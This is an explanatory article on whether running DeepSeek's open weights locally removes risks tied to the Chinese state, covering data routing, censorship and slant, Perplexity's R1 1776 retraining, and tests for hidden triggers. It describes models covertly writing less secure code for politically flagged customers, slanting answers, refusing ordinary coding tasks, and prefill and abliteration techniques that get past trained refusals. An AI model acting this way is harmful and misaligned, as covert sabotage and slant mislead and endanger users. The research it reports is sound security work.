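# The open-weights argument about DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state

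## The argument and what running the model locally cuts off

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial-intelligence company in Hangzhou. It makes large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It became famous outside China in January 2025 with R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out its working before answering. Analysts estimated that R1 cost a fraction of what American competitors spent on their models. Within days, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's App Store, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US history, NBC DFW reported that month.

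DeepSeek offered R1 as a hosted service and as a download. The hosted service, an app or a programming interface (API) for developers, sends the user's prompts to a model on DeepSeek's own servers. For the download, DeepSeek published R1's weights, the 671 billion learned numbers that determine the model's output, and anyone with enough hardware may copy and run them. This makes R1 an open-weights model. It is not fully open source, which would require DeepSeek to also release the training data and code so that others could rebuild the model. Developers often call both kinds of model "open source", which causes some of the confusion in this dispute.

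Many open-source developers argue that DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state matter little to people who download the model and run it on their own machines. They reason that any obligations the company has to Beijing don't extend to a copy of the model on a computer in Ohio.

### The alleged ties, and how they could reach a user

The allegations come mostly from the US government. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. According to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that the company sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a designated Chinese military company. The committee also found that DeepSeek covertly slants its answers towards party propaganda, as Chinese law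 requires. In 2025 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign firms that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that by June 2026 the Trump administration had still not added it because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. The evidence is of mixed quality. Anyone can read Chinese law or ask the model a political question, but the military claim, as Reuters reported it, rests on an official's word. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) itself describes DeepSeek as privately owned.

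People who make the open-weights argument don't need to deny any of this. They ask how the ties, even if they are as close as the committee believes, could affect someone who already has the weights.

The Chinese state could use its ties to DeepSeek against a user in four ways. It could obtain the user's data (prompts, uploaded documents and account details). It could shape the model's political answers, either through censorship, where the model refuses or evades a topic, or by slanting the answers it does give. It could get DeepSeek to train hidden behaviour into the model, such as a backdoor that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Or it could exploit the user's reliance on DeepSeek for the next version.

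Only data collection needs a live connection between the user and the company. If DeepSeek trained political slant or hidden behaviour into the model, either would be in the weights and come with the download. Reliance on DeepSeek works through future releases. Running the model locally should therefore do a great deal to keep users' data from the company but, by itself, very little about what is in the weights.

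### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. At the end of January 2025, Wolf replied to an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. Amodei had called DeepSeek's staff "smart, curious researchers" but "beholden to an authoritarian government", and argued that R1 made controls on chip exports to China more important.

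Wolf found the essay "quite painful to read". Wolf's main complaint, in a reply that a podcast read aloud as *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*, was that Amodei had treated an openly available model as a weapon in a race between two countries. Wolf wrote that every company in the world could now download and use DeepSeek "without sending data to a specific country", such as China, and without depending on a specific company or server. Teams around the world had already published several hundred models adapted from the original. Wolf also argued that open models would make outages less damaging. If AI assistants become as basic as internet access, an outage at a single supplier could stop much of the economy, but open models let many independent providers, or the user's own device, do the same job.

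Wolf and Amodei were partly answering different questions. Amodei worried about what the Chinese state could do with AI as strong as America's, and an American company running R1 on its own computers does nothing to lessen that risk. Wolf's point is about that company's data. He can be right about this while Amodei is also right about chips, so Wolf's point isn't enough to rebut the case for export controls.

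The point circulated widely that week. NBC DFW reported that unnamed experts considered DeepSeek's technology safe to use in the United States because companies could run it on their own servers without sending data back to China.

Both sides have a commercial interest in this argument. Hugging Face hosts DeepSeek's weights and the models that others derive from them, and its business grows when companies feel free to build on open models, including Chinese ones. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with DeepSeek's. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to look at the mechanism and give less weight to anyone's confidence.

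In December 2024, before R1 came out, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned in a French podcast about building applications on Chinese models. If China became by far the strongest country in AI, he said, it could spread "certain cultural aspects" that the Western world might not want. ITdaily's *Hugging Face concerned about 'censored' Chinese open source models* gave the example of a DeepSeek model that would write a historical overview of the 1980s but stop as soon as the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square came up. Chinese models did, however, have very firm opinions on whether Taiwan belongs to China.

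The two Hugging Face statements are compatible because Wolf was talking about where data goes and whom a company depends on, while Delangue was talking about what the model outputs. Delangue's remedy in the podcast was to spread AI capability across many countries so that no one or two dominate, and he did not tell developers to avoid Chinese models. Still, someone who has heard only Wolf's statement could easily think that downloading the model resolves every concern.

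Eric Hartford makes the angriest version of the argument. Hartford produces Dolphin, a family of "uncensored" models, by retraining other developers' open weights to refuse less, and so depends on companies continuing to publish them. On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, published a critical assessment of DeepSeek. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called it "a political hit piece disguised as science" and accused CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, of protecting American companies from cheap competition. Hartford also wrote that the weights "don't phone home", meaning that they don't send data back to DeepSeek.

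Hartford's position is more careful than Wolf's, despite the rhetoric. He grants that prompts to DeepSeek's own service pass through Chinese infrastructure and calls this a real problem. He also grants that the models are easier to jailbreak (talk out of their safety rules) than heavily safety-tuned American ones, and that they sometimes echo Chinese government views because DeepSeek is subject to Chinese censorship law. He calls all of these "engineering challenges" that a competent developer can test for and handle. Whether that label fits political slant depends on the model's weights, so cutting off the network doesn't settle it.

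### From prompt to answer on the user's own machine

The technical core of the argument is sound, as the steps of running R1 locally show. A local copy consists of large files of numbers, called weights, and some small files that describe how to arrange them. The user starts a program that loads the weights into memory; Hartford suggests vLLM, llama.cpp, LM Studio or Hugging Face's Transformers library. When the user types a prompt, the program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then multiplies these lists by the weights, layer after layer, to produce a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

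Nothing in this loop opens a network connection. The weights are only used as numbers in multiplications, and the only output is text. Any contact with the outside world comes from the software around the model, which means the program that loads it, the operating system, or a tool the user has attached.

Some older formats for storing weights could carry executable code that ran when a user opened the file. R1's weights come in a newer format, safetensors, which holds only arrays of numbers and a description of them. DeepSeek also published some Python code with the weights that Hugging Face's library could use to assemble the model. A user who let the library run that code was trusting DeepSeek as they would any software author. But the code is short enough to read, and the common loading programs now support the model without it.

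Hartford proposes a test that anyone can carry out, which is to download the weights, run them locally, and watch a network monitor show "exactly zero packets" leaving the machine. That prediction is slightly too strong. The inference software vLLM, for example, has by default reported anonymous usage statistics to its own developers, so a tester may well see packets, but they don't come from the weights or go to DeepSeek. A stricter test is to unplug the network cable. The model still answers, and the user doesn't have to rely on a monitor to conclude that nothing leaked.

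The test works well for the data route but can't detect problems on the other three. A monitor would show the same flat line for a model with no political slant, one that recites the party's position on Taiwan, and a backdoored model whose trigger nobody had typed. The result also holds only for the set-up the tester watched. If a user turns the model into an agent by connecting it to tools for running code, browsing or sending messages, software with network access carries out some of the model's text as commands.

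### Three ways of running the same weights

Hartford's main charge is that CAISI conflated three situations in its report by counting downloads of the weights while warning of dangers specific to the app. Distinguishing the three is useful whether or not the charge is fair.

DeepSeek receives every prompt sent to its own service. DHS wrote in 2026 that creating an account also gives the company personal information and may let it track and "digitally fingerprint" users. DHS also wrote that Chinese law gives the government's cyber and intelligence arms extensive authority to access private companies' infrastructure. DeepSeek can also change the model, or put a filter in front of it, at any time.

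When a user runs the model on their own machine, DeepSeek receives no data and cannot change the downloaded copy. This protects data better than any hosted service does, including American ones. Hartford is right to stress the comparison with OpenAI, whose API customers send their prompts to OpenAI's servers.

R1 is difficult to run locally because it takes up roughly 670 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight. That requires a server with several data-centre chips, which few individuals have. Many people who say they run "DeepSeek" on a laptop are running a smaller, distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training a model from Alibaba or Meta on R1's outputs.

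In the remaining arrangement, someone else runs the weights and rents out access. Hartford says, correctly, that privacy then depends on the host and not on DeepSeek. A US cloud company running R1 on its own servers has no more reason to send prompts to Hangzhou than it has with any other model. The user has to trust the host instead of DeepSeek, which is a worthwhile exchange for most American firms. But the zero-packets test no longer applies, because every prompt leaves the user's premises.

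OpenRouter, one of Hartford's examples of a trusted host, is a broker that forwards each request to one of several companies that run the model, and DeepSeek's own service has been among them. A customer who does not restrict the choice may still send prompts to China. Chinese models' share of the tokens that US companies use through OpenRouter has been above 30 per cent every week since early February 2026 and has reached 46 per cent, according to CNBC figures cited in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026).

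The weights can be identical in all three arrangements. If DeepSeek trained the model to dodge questions about Tiananmen, it will also dodge them on an American host, unless someone has retrained it first.

Hartford is wrong to conclude from his list of what DeepSeek released (weights, architecture, training methodology, research papers) that people can "recreate it all from scratch", because DeepSeek did not publish the training data. Wolf, who is on the same side, acknowledged in a January 2025 reply to Amodei that the synthetic dataset was not public, and pointed to Open-R1, Hugging Face's project to rebuild it. DeepSeek also kept back its full training code and the far larger body of text on which it had trained R1's base model. These omissions are harmless to someone who only wants to use R1, but they remove the most direct way of checking what DeepSeek put into the model.

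### The federal ban of October 2026

American governments at first targeted the app. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the governor of New York banned DeepSeek's application from state-managed devices and networks, citing surveillance and censorship, and that Virginia barred state employees from downloading or using it. According to a summary by the legislation archive ETO AGORA, a federal provision for intelligence agencies' systems likewise names the DeepSeek "application, or any successor application or service". Such a rule fits the developers' argument fairly well because it restricts the service that collects data and has little obvious bearing on the weights alone.

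The order that DHS published on 20 October 2026 goes further. It requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove the ones they have. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the notice as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It does not cover national security systems. DHS had issued the order months before publication, on 24 July according to Bot Mutiny or 26 June according to Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

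The order almost certainly covers weights that run on other people's machines when the customer is a federal civilian agency. An American contractor that builds a document-search tool on R1 and hosts it in Virginia is selling a third-party service developed with a DeepSeek model, even if no prompt leaves the state. The word "implementations" is loose, and could naturally be read to include a retrained derivative of R1 too. The order does not apply when the customer is anyone else. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) noted that it does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek.

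The reasons DHS gave are narrower than the ban. Most concern data, including servers in China, the collection of personal information, and prompts from government staff that could yield "actionable intelligence". Those reasons apply to DeepSeek's own service, not to the contractor in Virginia. DHS also cited security research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which the contractor does not use. Only one sentence concerns the models themselves, which DHS wrote "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Model weights are a file of numbers, so they cannot contain malware in the usual sense of a program that runs by itself, but they can contain a backdoor in the model's behaviour. If DHS meant that, it is the only stated risk that would remain when the model runs on an American server.

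An agency may still have good practical reasons for a blunt rule, because a procurement officer can check a supplier's name more easily than the path a prompt takes through a vendor's cloud. Even the blunt rule is hard to apply, since a vendor's product may contain a DeepSeek model without the agency knowing. In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) described such third-party uses as a major tracking challenge. Agencies that could not do without a product had 60 days to request an exception, with a "compelling justification" and any safeguards they proposed instead.

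China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security. Telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua made a point similar to Wolf's in Zhang's article for the state-run Global Times. Ma said that anyone can obtain the models and deploy them independently, so Washington can keep them out of federal agencies but cannot stop their wider adoption.

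## Removing the censorship: R1 1776 and tests for political slant

Anyone who has R1's weights can retrain the model to change its political answers. The American search company Perplexity did so in February 2025, and developers who make the open-weights argument often cite its version, R1 1776, as proof that censorship in a downloaded model can be fixed.

People who cite R1 1776 tend to treat three claims as one: that retraining can remove a model's refusals, that it can remove political slant from its answers, and that slant matters to a given user. There is good evidence that retraining can remove refusals, but much less that it can remove slant. Whether slant matters depends on what the user wants the model for.

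### How Chinese rules get into the weights

China's interim measures on generative AI, issued in 2023, require AI services to produce content that upholds "core socialist values". They also forbid, in vague terms, content that incites "the overturn of the socialist system" or harms the nation's image, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the US-based China Media Project, explains that a company must file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before the public in China may use it. The filing includes the company's rules for vetting training data, its list of test questions and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that trigger an incomplete answer. In May 2025, a standards committee under the regulator published sample test questions. One, listed under separatism,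 asks how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan.

A company can comply with China's censorship rules by filtering its hosted service to block prompts or answers containing certain words. It can also train the model to comply, by selecting the training data or by rewarding approved answers in post-training. Only the effects of training remain in the downloaded model. The rules govern services offered to the public in China, so a model on Hugging Face could in principle be uncensored. But a second, uncensored model for foreigners would cost money and might annoy the regulator.

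DeepSeek seems to have done both. ChinaFile reports that R1, on DeepSeek's own service, would write out its reasoning about a sensitive question, then delete it and tell the user it could not answer. A language model only adds tokens to a text, so the deletion must have come from software around the model. Someone running R1 locally doesn't have that software.

In January 2025 an older model, DeepSeek-V2, answered questions about 1989 and about Xi Jinping when run on a laptop, while DeepSeek's chat site refused both. The site was running a newer model by then, so the difference does not prove that all the censorship was in the service. On Nebius, a cloud company with data centres in Finland and France, a DeepSeek model also refused the question about 1989, and it answered the one about Xi in Chinese, in the style of a state news agency. Nebius had no reason to add a Chinese filter, so that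 behaviour almost certainly came from the weights.

A local copy can also be more restricted than the hosted version. Colville and colleagues compared two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The downloadable version stayed close to the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The hosted version could search the web, and on some of the same questions it gave balanced answers that drew on sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others it began to answer, then stopped and showed a refusal message, apparently because of a filter.

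### How Perplexity retrained R1

The newsletter The Batch described Perplexity's method in *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. The team then built a classifier, a program that recognises text about those topics in several languages, and used it to pick out 40,000 prompts that were very likely to be sensitive. The team removed prompts containing personal information.

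Each prompt then needed a factual answer and a chain of reasoning in R1's style, because training on answers alone could have taught the model to stop reasoning. Perplexity found this step among the hardest, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, and has not disclosed where the answers and reasoning came from. Finally, the team post-trained R1 on these examples, adjusting its weights to make similar answers more likely.

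The unknown source of the answers used to train R1 1776 matters because whoever wrote them chose the point of view that replaced the Chinese Communist Party's. Users of R1 1776 now rely on Perplexity's judgement instead of DeepSeek's on 300 contentious topics. Most users outside China would accept that change, but they can't inspect it.

Sherwood News' *Perplexity claims to have purged Chinese censorship and propaganda* reprinted examples from Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, of questions that the retrained model would now answer. One was how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 did not address the financial question. R1 1776 explained that Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips and also sells to China, so trouble in the Taiwan Strait could hurt both its supply and its sales. An investor with no interest in Chinese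 politics would want that answer, but the original model did not give it because the question contained the words "Taiwan's independence".

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges rated how likely each model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" response, according to Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*. The Batch reported that the judges rated all of R1 1776's answers uncensored, whereas the original R1 had censored its answers to about 85 per cent of the sensitive queries. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, censored about 73 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 5 per cent.

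The retraining did little or no harm to the model's other abilities. R1 1776 and the original scored within a few tenths of a point of each other on three of four public benchmarks. On the fourth, AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, R1 1776 scored 79.8 per cent against 80.96 for the original, a difference of about a third of one problem.

Perplexity designed the test and chose its topics, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The score still shows that a small company could stop most of R1's refusals within a month of the model's release, and DeepSeek had no way to prevent it.

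Perplexity removed R1 1776 from its API in August 2025. It had published the new weights under the MIT licence, so people who have them may keep using and sharing them.

### Compression brought the refusals back

A fixed list of questions finds only the censorship that its writers thought to look for. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tried to get models to list their own forbidden topics. They wrote the start of the model's response, with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and let the model continue. They used each topic the model listed to start another round. As a separate check, they had the model write six requests about each topic, and counted the topic as refused if the model refused half or more of them.

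They ran this on one of DeepSeek's distilled models, a 70-billion-weight model based on Meta's Llama. The distilled model refused to discuss Taiwan, Tibet, human rights and other topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, although Llama itself answered questions about them. DeepSeek's censorship had therefore passed into an American model through R1's outputs. Asking the distilled model what it would refuse to discuss did not reveal these topics.

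When the model refused, it almost always produced an empty reasoning section followed by an apology. When the researchers began the reasoning with "I know that", the model described the 1989 protests in detail. So it still contained the information but had been trained not to use it, which helps to explain why 40,000 examples were enough to undo the refusals.

Rager and colleagues then tested Perplexity's retrained version of this smaller model. At full precision, it refused none of the party-sensitive topics. They also tested it after quantization, which rounds each weight to a coarser value to save memory. At 8 bits per weight, the model refused ten groups of these topics and answered a request to explain Tiananmen Square with the same empty reasoning and apology as before the retraining. Perplexity's retraining may have changed many weights only slightly, in which case rounding could have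 cancelled some of the changes, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

Perplexity had not noticed the problem. It had evaluated the full-precision model but served customers the compressed one through its API, as one of its engineers confirmed to the researchers. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

This is a problem for the open-weights argument because people who run models on their own machines are the most likely to compress them. Perplexity's page on Hugging Face links to 12 quantized versions of the full-size R1 1776. Rager and colleagues tested only the smaller model, so those versions may be unaffected. But a user would have to test the file they run to find out, because Perplexity's score applies to a different one.

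Microsoft also retrained R1, with a different aim. *MAI-DS-R1* reports using about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases, and another 110,000 examples of safety and "non-compliance", which teach a model to refuse harmful requests. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that measures which controversial requests models will fulfil, compared both retrained models with DeepSeek's originals. Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* reported that the retraining made little difference on American political speech, and that Microsoft's version refused such requests outright more often than any other model based on V3. Interconnects concluded that the retrained models answer better on China but often worse on subjects closer to Western users, and called much of the "uncensored" marketing lip service. That criticism is a little unfair to Perplexity,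 which had only promised to remove Chinese censorship.

Small differences in SpeechMap's results don't mean much, because an AI model grades the answers. SpeechMap warns that different AI judges grade the same answers differently, and that some models refuse a request but then carry it out.

### Slant is harder to measure and to remove

Slanted answers from R1 seem to be more common than refusals, and they are harder to spot. ChinaFile reports that researchers at the University of Southern California asked R1 more than 600 politically sensitive questions, and that it gave no answer to fewer than 2 per cent of them. More than 11 per cent of the answers did not match the question or the model's own reasoning. Siyi Zhou, one of the researchers, described the more common problem as "soft censorship" and propaganda-like language. A developer who counted only refusals on these questions would have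 found almost no censorship. Perplexity's figure of 85 per cent for the same model came from different questions and a much broader definition of censorship.

The problem persists in newer models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes Chinese open-weights models that refuse sensitive questions and also state falsehoods or leave out key facts.

Colville and colleagues tested models for what the party calls information guidance, which means steering opinion through what people are told as well as what is withheld. The models came from ten companies, some Chinese and some foreign firms building on Chinese weights, and they found none completely free of it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, for example, discussed the Tiananmen massacre in several languages but followed the party line on human rights in Tibet.

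The foreign models are the most relevant to the open-weights argument. Abeja, a Japanese company with government funding, built a model on Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations of abuse alongside Beijing's denials. In one answer, it wrote that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users built on DeepSeek's V3, seemed to fall back on its original training when users wrote in Chinese or made typing errors in certain sensitive questions. The researchers also report guided answers from "abliterated" versions of DeepSeek, which developers had altered to remove their tendency to refuse.

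The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works to counter foreign influence, paid for this qualitative study. The researchers asked each question three times and read the answers for known propaganda techniques. This method can show that slant survives in a model, but not how often a user would encounter it. It also doesn't show that retraining can't remove slant, since a company like Abeja was trying to make a small model good at Japanese and may never have looked for slant. Perplexity did look for it, and its judges could mark down a sanitised answer, but a reader would need an independent test for subtler slant before believing that R1 1776 has none.

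CAISI's September 2025 evaluation measured slant by asking models questions and checking their answers against a list of party narratives. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the American models did. The ratio alone is of limited use to a user, because four times a very low rate may still be low.

CAISI gave actual rates by language when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking two months later. On average, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, with very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. These figures are not comparable with those from September because CAISI had since added questions and narratives to the test.

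SpeechMap found the same divide between languages when it put 50 China-related questions to DeepSeek's models in Chinese, English and Finnish. In Chinese, V3 gave complete answers to 52 per cent of them, R1 to 30 per cent and R1-0528 to 2 per cent. In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than R1, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025). Even in English, though, both versions of R1 asserted that Arunachal Pradesh, which India governs, had belonged to China since ancient times. The pattern was partly reversed in Alibaba's Qwen3. In English it aggressively defended China's actions in Xinjiang, but in Thai and Hindi it cited Amnesty International's criticisms.

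### Does the slant come from the state or from the data?

Hartford replied to CAISI that a model trained on Chinese data will have Chinese views, and that this isn't a security flaw. He is right that a slanted answer about Taiwan doesn't give an intruder access to anyone's computer. His explanation for the slant also has some support. *Cross-National Audit* gave language models about 135 political prompts for each of 37 countries, in English and in a local language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government. A state that controls its press shapes the text models learn from, even if it has no ties to the companies that make them.

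Something similar happens with American models. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested ten models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, by asking for flyers and poems critical of governments. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about governments that restrict speech and 14 per cent of requests about those that don't. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, could not determine why the rates differed.

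But Chinese data can't fully explain DeepSeek's answers. R1 and R1-0528 came from the same V3 family, yet the share of complete answers in Chinese fell from 30 per cent to 2 per cent in the four months between them. The Chinese internet did not change that much in that time, so DeepSeek probably changed its post-training. The China Media Project suggests a motive, reporting that 72 local governments in China were adapting DeepSeek's model for their services by the end of February 2025. That evidence is circumstantial, but it fits the timing.

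Hartford also complained, wrongly, that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with any other open models. One of the four American models in the evaluation was OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. Still, a single open model is a weak basis for comparison, and CAISI would have done better to add others from Europe and the United States.

### Which users the slant affects

Most businesses don't ask a model about Taiwan. Carl Franzen, executive editor of VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that their customers are more likely to ask "Where is my order?" The political slant in CAISI's results is close to irrelevant for a company that wants a chatbot to answer that question, or for a programmer who wants help with code. On some other subjects, DeepSeek may be the less restrictive choice. SpeechMap ranked 19 AI companies by their willingness to help with controversial speech, and OpenAI came 16th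 and Anthropic 18th.

The censorship matters to a newspaper that summarises reports from Asia, a school that uses a chatbot to teach history, or an analyst who studies the chip supply chain. It could harm Chinese speakers outside China the most, because DeepSeek's models are most evasive in Chinese.

Some affected users won't know that they are using a Chinese model. Colville and colleagues point out that the licences on these weights generally don't require a company to name the model it built its product on. Hartford's view that slant is an engineering challenge works for a developer who knows to test for it, but a factory worker in Japan who asks Abeja's model about Xinjiang depends on Abeja to have tested it for slant.

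## Hidden behaviour: insecure code, backdoors and agents

Very few people can spot quietly weakened software, even if they know enough Chinese history to recognise a slanted answer about Tiananmen. If a model leaves a gap in the login code for a bank's website, the site may work normally until an intruder finds the gap.

Hartford's network monitor can't catch this, because the model only has to produce text, which the user then copies into a product that runs on the open internet. The harm may come months later, on a different machine, after the user has deleted the model.

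Inspecting the weights doesn't help much either. If an ordinary program treated Tibetan customers differently, a reviewer could find the line of code responsible, but a language model has no such line because the same weights contribute to many behaviours. Researchers can trace some simple behaviours to parts of a model, but nobody can read a file of 671 billion weights and list what the model will do.

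That leaves testing, which covers only the inputs that testers think of. R1's vocabulary has roughly 130,000 tokens, so there are about two quadrillion possible three-token sequences. Testing them all at a thousand a second would take about 70,000 years. Testers therefore have to guess at likely triggers, and for a Chinese model the obvious guesses are political.

### CrowdStrike's test of R1

The best-known test of this kind is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) by CrowdStrike, an American security company. CrowdStrike used R1's raw weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the results.

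The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. They changed only the opening sentence, which told the model that it was an assistant that generates code. They added a type of customer, a political or geographical detail, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". None of these details was relevant to the task. The researchers ran every task five times in each of 121 settings because a model's answers vary, which made 30,250 prompts for each model.

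A second language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check these scores, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen answers by the same rules. The model identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt contained no trigger. Lawfare gives 16 per cent for a Western open model in the same test, so R1 was fairly ordinary by this measure. R1's rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. The increase was 8.2 percentage points, or about 43 per cent of the original rate, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

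CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several triggers, including mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In one example, R1 wrote payment software for a Tibetan financial institution with secret values typed directly into the code. The code wasn't valid PHP, the language the task called for, but R1's reply included the claim that it followed "PayPal's best practices". In a follow-up test, R1 built a web application for Uyghurs with a working sign-up form and an administrator's page that anyone could open without logging in. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

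R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. Its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, sometimes with pieces of code, but its answer was then a one-line apology. No outside filter was in place, so the refusal must have come from the weights. CrowdStrike saw similar and often more extreme results in the distilled version based on Llama.

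The Tibet figure probably overstates the typical effect. CrowdStrike describes increases of "up to 50%", so this example is at or near the top of 121 settings, and the most extreme of many results is usually partly due to chance. Each setting produced only 250 answers, so the increase amounts to about 20 of them. The consistent direction of the effect across several political triggers is better evidence than this one figure. The scoring model is another weakness. Random scoring errors would not create a difference between Tibet and a neutral customer, but a scorer that reacted to the word "Uyghur" in the code might, and CrowdStrike does not report hiding such words from it.

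CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Falun Gong" with something bad, and that this association affected unrelated work. Researchers had already seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave on one narrow task makes it misbehave on others. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm its explanation.

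If the explanation is right, it weakens Hartford's reply to CAISI that a model's Chinese views aren't a security flaw, because the training that gave R1 those views would also have unintentionally made its code less secure for some customers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, similarly argues that Chinese models in general can carry security vulnerabilities into foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS, 2026).

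### Attempts to repeat the result

The first public attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller version of the test, with 20 tasks, two of CrowdStrike's main triggers and a neutral control. After five runs of each, the testers saw no noticeable difference. They also saw none with a simpler scorer that gave yes-or-no answers to questions about specific flaws.

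gersonkroiz warned that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design and that the testers had no security background. Their test was also too small to settle the matter. With 100 answers per trigger, an effect as large as the Tibet one would mean about 27 vulnerable answers instead of 19, and chance alone could easily hide or produce a difference of eight.

Booz Allen, a consulting firm and large US government contractor, ran a related test in May 2026 on four newer Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt named the US government as the customer. The increase was 130 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder but only 5 per cent for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Claude's code became more secure.

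DeepSeek's 5 per cent is hard to distinguish from noise. Booz Allen ran 3,389 trials but could score only 1,016, because the models refused so many requests. The trials covered five models, eight tasks, 27 triggers and two languages, so there was fewer than one scored answer for every two combinations. The firm also says the Chinese models refused every task aimed at China while completing matching tasks aimed at Russia, but its own chart of China-related tasks shows no average refusal rate above 80 per cent. Booz Allen sells AI testing and wants the US government to ban Chinese models from government work and critical infrastructure. Even so, it found no backdoors in the generated code and wrote that it had no proof anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally.

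Perplexity's R1 1776 would be a good way to test CrowdStrike's explanation. If political training weakens the code, a version without that training should write equally good code for Tibet and for everyone else. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

The closest evidence is an experiment on Qwen3-Coder by Hirundo, a company that sells the removal of unwanted behaviour from models. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes how Hirundo had the model build the same small web service repeatedly, changing only the customer's name. Hirundo then ran the finished apps and attacked them, which is a much stricter test than asking another model to judge the code. Attacks succeeded on 70 per cent of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one, according to Mimura (三村, 2026), who covered the study for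 the Japanese site Security Measures Lab. This comparison alone doesn't show whether the model wrote worse code for the US company or better code for the Chinese one.

Even when the prompts included an instruction to write secure code, the American contractor's apps were still 27 per cent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, though Hirundo built only 70 apps per prompt for this test. Hirundo then retrained the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the differences between customers disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the retrained model produced working apps as often as the original.

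This is the best evidence so far for the idea that weak code is a side effect of political training. It also supports the open-weights argument, since only someone with the weights could have made the repair. But Luria was describing Hirundo's own product, and the repair was made to a 30-billion-parameter Alibaba model. Nobody has shown that it would work on R1.

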